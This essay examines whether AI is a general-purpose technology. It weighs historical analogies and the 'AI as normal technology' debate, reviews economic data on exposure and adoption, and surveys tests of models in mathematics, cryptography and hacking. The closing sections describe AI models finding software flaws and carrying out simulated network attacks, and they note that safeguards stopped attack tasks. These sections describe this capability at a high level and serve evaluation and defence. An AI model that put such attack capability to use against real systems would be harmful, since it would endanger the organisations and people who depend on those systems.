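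The comparison with nuclear technology works much less well for telling peaceful and harmful uses apart. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has agreements on this basis with nearly 50 countries. France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel, so Klyman and Piliero go too far in saying that the two processes have no peaceful purpose. But inspectors at least know which nuclear plants to watch, while AI has no equivalent process to monitor.

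AI is also easier to move than nuclear technology. Reactors, centrifuges and missiles are bulky, and intelligence agencies have only a small number of nuclear states to follow, whereas a model's weights are a file that can be easily copied. Private companies also do most of the work in AI. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two. The United States and the Soviet Union owned the nuclear arsenals they limited, but a treaty on AI would have to bind companies that own the chips and employ the experts.

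Countries agreed on nuclear controls after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, so governments would have to base AI controls on forecasts that many people dispute.

Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend borrowing from agreements that limit behaviour. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres, such as operating very close to the other side's ships, but did not limit the ships themselves. It didn't go out of date as navies changed. They also recommend sharing safety technology, as they say the United States did with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

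Another proposed model for governing AI is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no international body to carry out inspections. This makes it easier to copy for AI, but the precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mainly hurts the country where it happens. Public opposition then held the industry back in many places. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, but the Soviet Union suffered the worst of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because a war between great powers is one of the main routes to catastrophe.

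### The objection that nothing is new

Each of AI's features has a precedent. Electricity reached every industry without endangering civilisation. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and people copied software illegally long before model weights became a concern. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI developers already relied heavily on AI in 2025, so further automation of their work may just continue a gradual trend.

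One reply is that the speed-up depends on how much of the work is automated. If a tool does half the work of a 100-day research project almost instantly, the project takes 50 days, so it goes twice as fast. If the tool does 90 per cent of the work, the project goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last tenth of the work. The decades in which computers did only part of the design work are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if they did almost all of it. This calculation assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments, holds the project up.

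The other reply concerns the combination. Societies coped with each earlier technology partly because it lacked one of the features that people now worry about in AI:

- Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the materials were scarce and the plants were large.
- Companies could release software with serious flaws and repair it later because the flaws rarely killed many people.
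- Regulators could deal with electricity one building or appliance at a time because accidents were local.

A cheaply copied AI system that could help to cause a catastrophe would defeat all three methods.

The argument from combination is better than saying that AI is unprecedented, since any technology is unique if the list of features is long enough. Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten things that are true of AI but not of nuclear weapons, including that private companies lead the field and that AI can resemble human intelligence. Such differences matter only if they change what a government can do. The combination does change that, but the argument still depends on the separate premise about catastrophic capability.

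### How factories adopted electricity

The best-known historical argument for expecting slow change is the economic historian Paul David's comparison, in *Computer and Dynamo*, of the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that companies were buying computers everywhere while productivity barely grew. David pointed out that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity in factories, with a large gain coming nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

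David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades output in American manufacturing grew by less than one per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was more than five per cent. In the same decade electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

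The delay had several causes. Cheap electricity from large regional power stations arrived only after about 1914, partly because utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments. Many factories also had working machinery driven by water or steam, and they would have lost money by replacing it and its shafts.

The large savings came when companies built new factories with a motor on every machine. Without heavy overhead shafts, the buildings could be lighter and only one storey high, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

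Electricity was only part of the reason for the boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. A growing number of workers had also finished high school and could learn new routines quickly.

David and Wright compare the United States with Britain. Britain started later, and Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, but by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Britain could adopt a finished technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. But its productivity grew much more slowly than America's had in the 1920s, which David and Wright attribute partly to weaker training and education.

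The forty-year figure reflects the costs and policies of the country that went first, so it can differ elsewhere. A country that started later moved faster, and the same technology brought a smaller benefit where employers and schools were less prepared for it.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor build on this history in "AI as Normal Technology," their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other tools, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

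*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages that run at different speeds, and Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users adopt the product and make simple apps with it. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt, perhaps to a world where everyone has software made just for them. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. The last stage shows up in economic statistics and is the slowest, because it often needs many people to change together.

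Their evidence that methods are slow to become working products includes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The American software company Epic sold it to hospitals after it did well in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in many patients meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

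Self-driving cars show how the need for safety slows learning. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also learn from their own experience, but they took more than two decades to develop because their developers could not let them crash millions of times on public roads.

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor cite different precedents. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the more careful Waymo pulled ahead of more aggressive rivals. They concede that social media is an exception, because it is hard to prove which harms a recommendation algorithm caused.

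In all these cases, regulators learned from many accidents, each of which society survived. That is a good reason to expect ordinary AI accidents to become less common, but it is weak evidence about disasters so large that regulators would have to prevent the first one instead of learning from it.

In their September follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader could accept one without the other. The history of electric factories supports only the economic argument. Their safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems from outside, through monitoring, limited permissions and protection of likely targets.

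### Fast adopters and new kinds of work

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the main published reply, came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapidly automated AI research. In it, the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying medical software, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors, lawyers and officials were already consulting chatbots without waiting for institutional approval. The three adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology well and have strong reasons to use their newest models immediately.

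In their reply, Alexander and colleagues also dispute that self-driving cars reveal a limit on how fast a machine can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because they used data inefficiently. Alexander and colleagues agree that AI's role in research will grow gradually, but think this growth could still become extremely fast. They expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that would make most of the proposed limits irrelevant.

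Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that self-improvement would not remove limits outside the system, such as the need for a clinical trial or a change in the law. This is convincing for the economy as a whole, but less so for catastrophic risk, which depends much less on average adoption. A small group planning an attack doesn't have to rebuild a factory or satisfy a regulator. Slow adoption can even increase the risk, if a hospital that takes ten years to bring in new software takes just as long to bring in better defences.

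In a second reply, oliviahelens questions the choice of electricity as a precedent, arguing that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but little about the technology they are adopting. A change could take fifty years and still be unprecedented. Oliviahelens also argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI imitates the thinking itself. Even for speed of adoption, the reply's preferred comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years to spread.

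The essay also offers a competing historical example from computer chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to zero. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. For some years a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

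Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They treat chess as an exception because it rewards very fast calculation, which most real work does not. The essay replies that AI has also passed people's previous limits in predicting protein shapes and proving theorems, neither of which depends mainly on speed. These examples weaken the claim that chess is a rare exception, though neither involves persuading people or managing an organisation.

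### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) revise their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that how fast society changes will depend more on people and organisations than on progress in the technology.

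Kapoor and colleagues explain their view with a chart of whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and complain that few others do.

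The largest change from 2025 is that Narayanan and Kapoor now pay more attention to self-improvement. In the September guide, they explained that they had barely discussed it because they thought it would not lead to superintelligence. In 2026 it is the first item on the new organisation's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of it, and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They think most existing tests exaggerate progress because they use tasks whose answers are easy to check.

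They have also become more critical of institutions. The 2025 essay treated slow adoption largely as a source of safety, although it also raised concerns about excessive bureaucracy. The new article gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials will become the bottleneck if AI finds promising drugs faster, and the next question should be how to speed up the trials. But the more such reforms succeed, the less anyone can rely on slow institutions for time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues would put more weight on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

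Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore narrower than the titles of the two 2025 essays suggest. Both sides now expect rapid technical progress and want to measure self-improvement. They still disagree about whether very capable systems could bypass the institutions meant to slow them down.

### How much a few cases can show

Klyman and Piliero mention researchers at the University of Cambridge who listed 55 different analogies for AI. With so many available, writers can find a historical precedent for almost any policy, and they often choose one based on what they already believe.

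There are few relevant cases. Suppose there have been 20 earlier general-purpose technologies and none caused a global catastrophe. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of one, a clean record would still occur more than a third of the time. With a 14 per cent chance each, it would occur about once in 20 times. The record would also probably look clean however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left to count the cases if a technology had destroyed civilisation.

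The criteria for a good outcome can also be too generous. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) looked at seven disruptions, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concluded that societies eventually absorbed all of them. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492. Those diseases helped kill most of the population of the Americas. World markets and European states absorbed the change, but many societies in the Americas did not survive it.

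Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how quickly AI will spread, but they say that no useful set of past cases exists for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. These positions are compatible because many technologies have spread through an economy and none has caused a global catastrophe. Their historical evidence is therefore much stronger on the speed of economic change than on the worst outcomes.

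By one measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far through the American economy as electricity had through its factories around 1900. David and Wright thought this made it too early to be disappointed in computers. But they refused to infer from this comparison that a surge in productivity must follow, or that computers would spread along the same curve, because the outcome depended on decisions that people had not yet made.

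A comparison with an earlier technology is more useful when it identifies a cause that we can look for in AI. Electrification was slow because companies had to replace expensive buildings and machines. AI reaches most offices through computers and internet connections they already have, so this cause of delay is weaker. Other causes, such as the need to retrain staff and reorganise work, may be just as strong. Makrehchi suggests watching whether labour markets, schools and courts adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months, and whether shortages of compute, energy and data continue to limit progress.

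## Economic data on how widely AI reaches

Economists had decades of hindsight when they judged whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. To find out sooner for AI, they have looked for signs in job advertisements, descriptions of what workers do, and records of how people use chatbots.

### Job advertisements

Companies need people with the right skills before they can do much with a new technology, so hiring should show its spread earlier than patents do. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) therefore compared 21 emerging technologies, including machine learning (methods by which a system learns from data), in 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019.

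They turned the usual criteria into four measures. To measure wide use, they calculated how evenly job advertisements mentioning a technology were spread across industries, using the Gini coefficient, which economists normally apply to incomes. It is 0 if the technology is equally common in every industry and 1 if a single industry has all of it. As signs of continuing improvement, they used the number of research jobs that mentioned the technology and the share of all jobs mentioning it that were in research. To see whether it prompted inventions in other industries, they calculated the Gini coefficient again for research jobs alone.

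The ranks are out of 16 because machine learning stands in for five closely related technologies, such as data mining. The 2019 results include these five.

| Technology | Gini, all jobs | Research jobs | Research share of jobs | Gini, research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
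| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
| CRISPR gene editing | 0.95 (15th) | 2,609 (5th) | 71.1% (1st) | 0.90 (11th) |

Only machine learning ranked near the top on every measure. It would have scored poorly in 2010, when just 7,255 advertisements mentioned it and its Gini coefficient was 0.78. A poor score can therefore mean a technology is young, and Goldfarb and colleagues say this may be true of quantum computing.

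In a check of the measures against patent records, the job data helped predict how many patents a technology would have five years later, even after accounting for its earlier patents.

The method ranks technologies against one another but sets no threshold for calling one general-purpose. A research job may also use machine learning without improving it, just as most biologists who use microscopes don't design them. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover chatbots.

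### Scoring the tasks in a job

Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but not how much of a job AI could speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, tried to estimate this for large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

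"GPTs are GPTs" used O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into 19,265 tasks. It classed a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. Human raters and GPT-4 made these judgments separately.

Interpreters and translators are an example of how these judgements become a score. Human raters judged that a chatbot alone could halve the time for 76.5 per cent of their tasks. A second score, which adds half the share of tasks where the chatbot would need extra software to do this, is 82.4 per cent. The 5.9-point difference is half that share, so about 12 per cent of tasks need extra software, and the remaining 12 per cent are not exposed. These percentages fit an occupation with 17 equally weighted tasks.

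| Label | Meaning | Translators' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed | A chatbot alone could at least halve the time | 13 |
| Exposed with software | Only software built on the model could do so | 2 |
| Not exposed | Neither could | 2 |

The lowest score is 13/17. The middle score adds two more tasks at half weight, which gives 14/17. The highest counts every exposed task in full, which gives 15/17, or 88 per cent.

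None of these figures is the share of the job that AI could take over. If all 17 tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for 15 of them, a translator would save about 44 per cent of the working day. Someone would still have to do the rest, including work that depends on meeting people in person, which the rating rules treat as not exposed.

Across all occupations, the human raters judged 15 per cent of tasks directly exposed and 47 per cent exposed once they included extra software. GPT-4's figures were 14 and 56 per cent. On the middle score, about 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks.

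These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The raters had to imagine a model that could process only 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year except what the user supplied. They also knew more about language models than about most of the jobs they were judging.

The labels were less reliable than they look. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81 per cent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each used that label for only about one task in seven, and assigning it at random at that rate would have produced agreement about 75 per cent of the time. They agreed considerably better on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software.

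### Asking a model what models can do

Later studies often had a language model do all the labelling. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that governments should not rely on scores produced this way. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. When Mouchel and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the label changed for more than 20 per cent of 18,796 tasks, although the tasks had not changed.

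They then gave the models recent news reports, summaries of academic papers, and survey answers about working conditions in each occupation. With this evidence, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6 per cent of the labels. The models also rated many more tasks as not exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, even though AI had improved greatly.

To test which labels were better, five people compared the labels in 200 cases where the two methods disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which label. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70 per cent of cases. All five were authors of the paper or members of their research group, so this is only modest support.

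The new scores also more closely matched records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This is only partly reassuring because, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, low use may just mean that organisations are slow to adopt AI. Some occupations also get much less news coverage than others. Their criticism of *GPTs are GPTs* is a little unfair, because that paper's main results came from human raters. But their advice to repeat such measurements regularly is sound, and a score from 2023 should not be used to describe AI in 2026.

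### What people use chatbots for

Another approach starts from what people already do with AI. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Microsoft, analysed 200,000 American conversations with the company's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They had a language model match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, once for what the user wanted and once for what the chatbot did. If a user asks how to fix a computer, for example, the user is solving a technical problem and the chatbot is giving technical advice.

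Each occupation then gets a score that adds up contributions from its activities:

contribution = importance of the activity in the job × share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task × share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity

Suppose an activity makes up a fifth of a job. If Copilot completes the task in 80 per cent of conversations and can handle a moderate part of the activity in half of them, the activity adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the score. Activities that make up less than 0.05 per cent of use add nothing.

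Media and communication workers scored 0.38 on average, computer occupations 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. Most occupations had at least some overlap with what people used Copilot for, because most jobs involve finding, writing or explaining information. The scores correlated at 0.73 with the 2023 predictions by Eloundou and colleagues about which jobs AI would suit, so those predictions were broadly right. They were less accurate about pay, since earlier work had found that AI suited high-paid jobs best, while Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.13 between pay and the scores.

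Use of Copilot also became more varied. In the first month, 20 kinds of user goal made up three-quarters of activity, compared with 28 in the last month. Tomlinson and colleagues think this was probably because different people had started using Copilot, since individual users tended to narrow what they did with it.

The scores describe activities, not the people doing them. Someone planning a holiday could raise the score for travel guides even if no travel guide used Copilot. The method also doesn't measure time saved, and usage differs between chatbots. People use Claude more for programming and mathematics, and ChatGPT more for writing.

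More recent data suggest that what AI could do is a poor guide to what people use it for. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compared its exposure scores with ChatGPT messages sent up to June 2026. For work-related messages, the correlation between an activity's exposure and its share of use was between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on the method. At a correlation of 0.25, exposure explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in use. When the comparison included personal messages, the correlation was roughly zero.

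### Do language models qualify?

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, argued that it was too early to put language models in the same category as the printing press. They applied four criteria from the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*: the technology is single and recognisable, is widely used, has many different uses, and has many spillovers (effects on other technologies and industries).

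It was unclear whether language models met any of the criteria for a general-purpose technology. Researchers don't agree on what a large language model is, including how big it must be. In 2024 most industries made little use of them, and building them took scarce chips and experts. They could be unreliable on material unlike their training data, which might limit their value to people who speak less common languages. Nobody could yet judge their spillovers. Rogers and Luccioni attribute ChatGPT's sudden popularity to its simple interface, since earlier versions of the underlying model had already been available to programmers.

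The objection that AI is a collection of technologies would also rule out electricity, which is a collection of generators, motors and grids. Goldfarb and colleagues found that machine learning was hard to separate from related fields, and 36 per cent of advertisements for data science jobs in 2019 also mentioned machine learning. The objection about narrow use was reasonable at the time but is now out of date, because any company with an internet connection can use a leading model, even though few organisations can build one. Unreliability is still a problem, but people have found many uses for AI despite it.

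Spillovers are the least settled of the four. Eloundou and colleagues found that extra software would roughly triple the share of exposed tasks, which they presented as a sign that language models would prompt further inventions. But the raters were imagining software that someone could build. Some already existed, such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and Casetext's legal research tool. These products show that spillovers occur, but not how large they are.

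### Adoption by companies and workers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed a larger share of workers, 32 per cent, because large companies are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50 to 60 per cent used it. By December 2026, a quarter of all firms used AI, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

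The longer trend is harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and now asks about AI used in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption under the old question had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68 per cent, which implies a rate of just under 10 per cent. Much of the apparent jump to 18 per cent probably came from the new wording.

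Other surveys give much higher numbers for roughly the same period. TechInformed reports that about 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right, because workers may use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge, and a company can count as an adopter even if only one department uses AI.

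Many workers and firms that use AI make only limited use of it. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Among the firms in the Census survey that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

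### Effects on productivity and profit

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than 80 per cent said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

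Executives could easily miss an effect of the size these adoption figures suggest. If 16 per cent of a company's employees use AI every day and it saves each of them 5 per cent of their time, the company saves 0.8 per cent of its working hours. Ordinary changes in sales or staffing could hide that. Employees might also spend the saved time on better work, or on nothing in particular, and neither would show up as more output per hour.

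Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better. This could mean that AI helps, or that well-run firms adopt it sooner. Only 2 per cent of firms using AI had reduced employment because of it, and 66 per cent used it to assist people with their tasks.

AI's realised effect on productivity is still small compared with its reach. This fits the early decades of electricity, when factories had motors but had not yet reorganised around them. It would also fit a technology that never raises productivity much, and the surveys can't yet show which case applies to AI.

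### Why wide use is weak evidence of danger

The data support calling AI a general-purpose technology, at least for work with information. It has spread across industries, it keeps improving, and companies build new products on it. Its reach into manual work is much smaller.

A Gini coefficient shows how many industries use a technology, but it doesn't measure the worst harm anyone could do with it, so it can't show whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the ranking by Goldfarb and colleagues, cloud computing came third for wide use and CRISPR second from last. Yet someone worried about an engineered pandemic would have much more reason to watch gene editing than online data storage.

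Exposure scores have the same limitation, because they give the same weight to halving the time needed to write a press release as to halving the time needed to plan a laboratory experiment. O*NET also describes ordinary occupations, so none of its tasks involves preparing an attack.

Usage data could miss the most dangerous uses. The main sample in *Working with AI* had about 100,000 conversations, and an activity counted towards an occupation's score only if it accounted for the equivalent of about 50 of them. This threshold sensibly removes noise from a study of jobs. But if one user in a million wanted help with a biological weapon, the sample would probably contain no such conversation, even though a service with hundreds of millions of users would have hundreds of such people.

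Disappointing productivity figures are not reassuring about catastrophic risk either, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise.

Wide use makes AI harder to govern. If a quarter of firms rely on AI, ordering a popular model offline would disrupt many businesses that had done nothing wrong, and a government might hesitate to do it even if the model were dangerous. But economic data cannot identify which models are dangerous. To find that out, someone has to test them on the tasks an attacker would need to carry out.

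## Tests of general models in science, cyberattack and biology

Cross-domain reach adds to catastrophic risk only if general models perform at expert level in fields where experts could do serious harm. By the end of 2026, the evidence of expert-level performance was strong in mathematics and computer security but much weaker in biology, where researchers have to test people in a laboratory as well as models on a computer.

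### Mathematics and cryptography

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists had long used to argue that many computing problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. The task is to decide whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm disproves this because its exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

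OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26 with a computer-checked proof, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic posted another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input. The result concerns how running time grows for very large problems, so it doesn't by itself make any practical computation faster.

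Cryptography is closer to practical harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but in 60 hours of work the model improved on the best known attack and, according to Anthropic, effectively halved the strength of the key. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength makes an attack far more than twice as fast. The model also found a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affects any system in use.

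In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that some systems still use. One provides a way around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents found them within weeks, with guidance from human experts.

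It is sometimes hard to establish how much human help a model had. In September an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all allegations. If the model had started from someone else's ideas, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

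There is also some doubt about how original these results are. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics work, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Outside mathematicians said that people had to clean up the proof before it was fully convincing. Limited originality matters more for science than for misuse, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with known methods.

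These results came from several models, some of them unreleased, so they don't show that any one model is an expert in everything. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as a general-purpose model, is a better test case because it attacked HAWK and also became known for breaking into software.

### How a general model became good at hacking

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations the model Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before similar models became widely available. The company had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting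 it. Anthropic writes that the model found nearly all of these flaws without human direction.

Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, quotes Anthropic's security researchers as calling this ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and adds that they had not explicitly trained the model for it. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the training data.

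If the account is right, a developer can produce a dangerous skill without trying to. But programming and hacking are closely related. Understanding exactly how a piece of code behaves makes it much easier to see how it could fail, and the text used to train models almost certainly includes many public descriptions of security flaws. The example therefore doesn't show that skill in programming would carry over to a distant field such as virology.

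Because programming and hacking are so closely related, a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at hacking, and must then try to block the harmful uses. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 simulated attack tasks. With the safeguards that ordinary customers get, it refused or was stopped at the first prompt every time.

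### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three out of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

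The Institute also ran a simulation involving operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Of these tests, it is the closest to an attack that could injure people. Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the model finished the simulation in three of ten attempts about a month later.

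These simulated networks were easier to attack than well-protected real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The skill a user needs also matters. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), an unnamed source said that Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models, with simpler instructions. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies still needed people to direct such models and check their work. A model can make this work easier for beginners and still be much more useful to experts.

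### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A successful attack on software usually requires finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The research group Epoch AI examined these two abilities separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

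The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to people looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much computing power. Epoch AI also cites a start-up's claim that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

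The software library curl is a harder test, because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it, but only one was a real security flaw, and its severity was low. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI is more favourable, saying that the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

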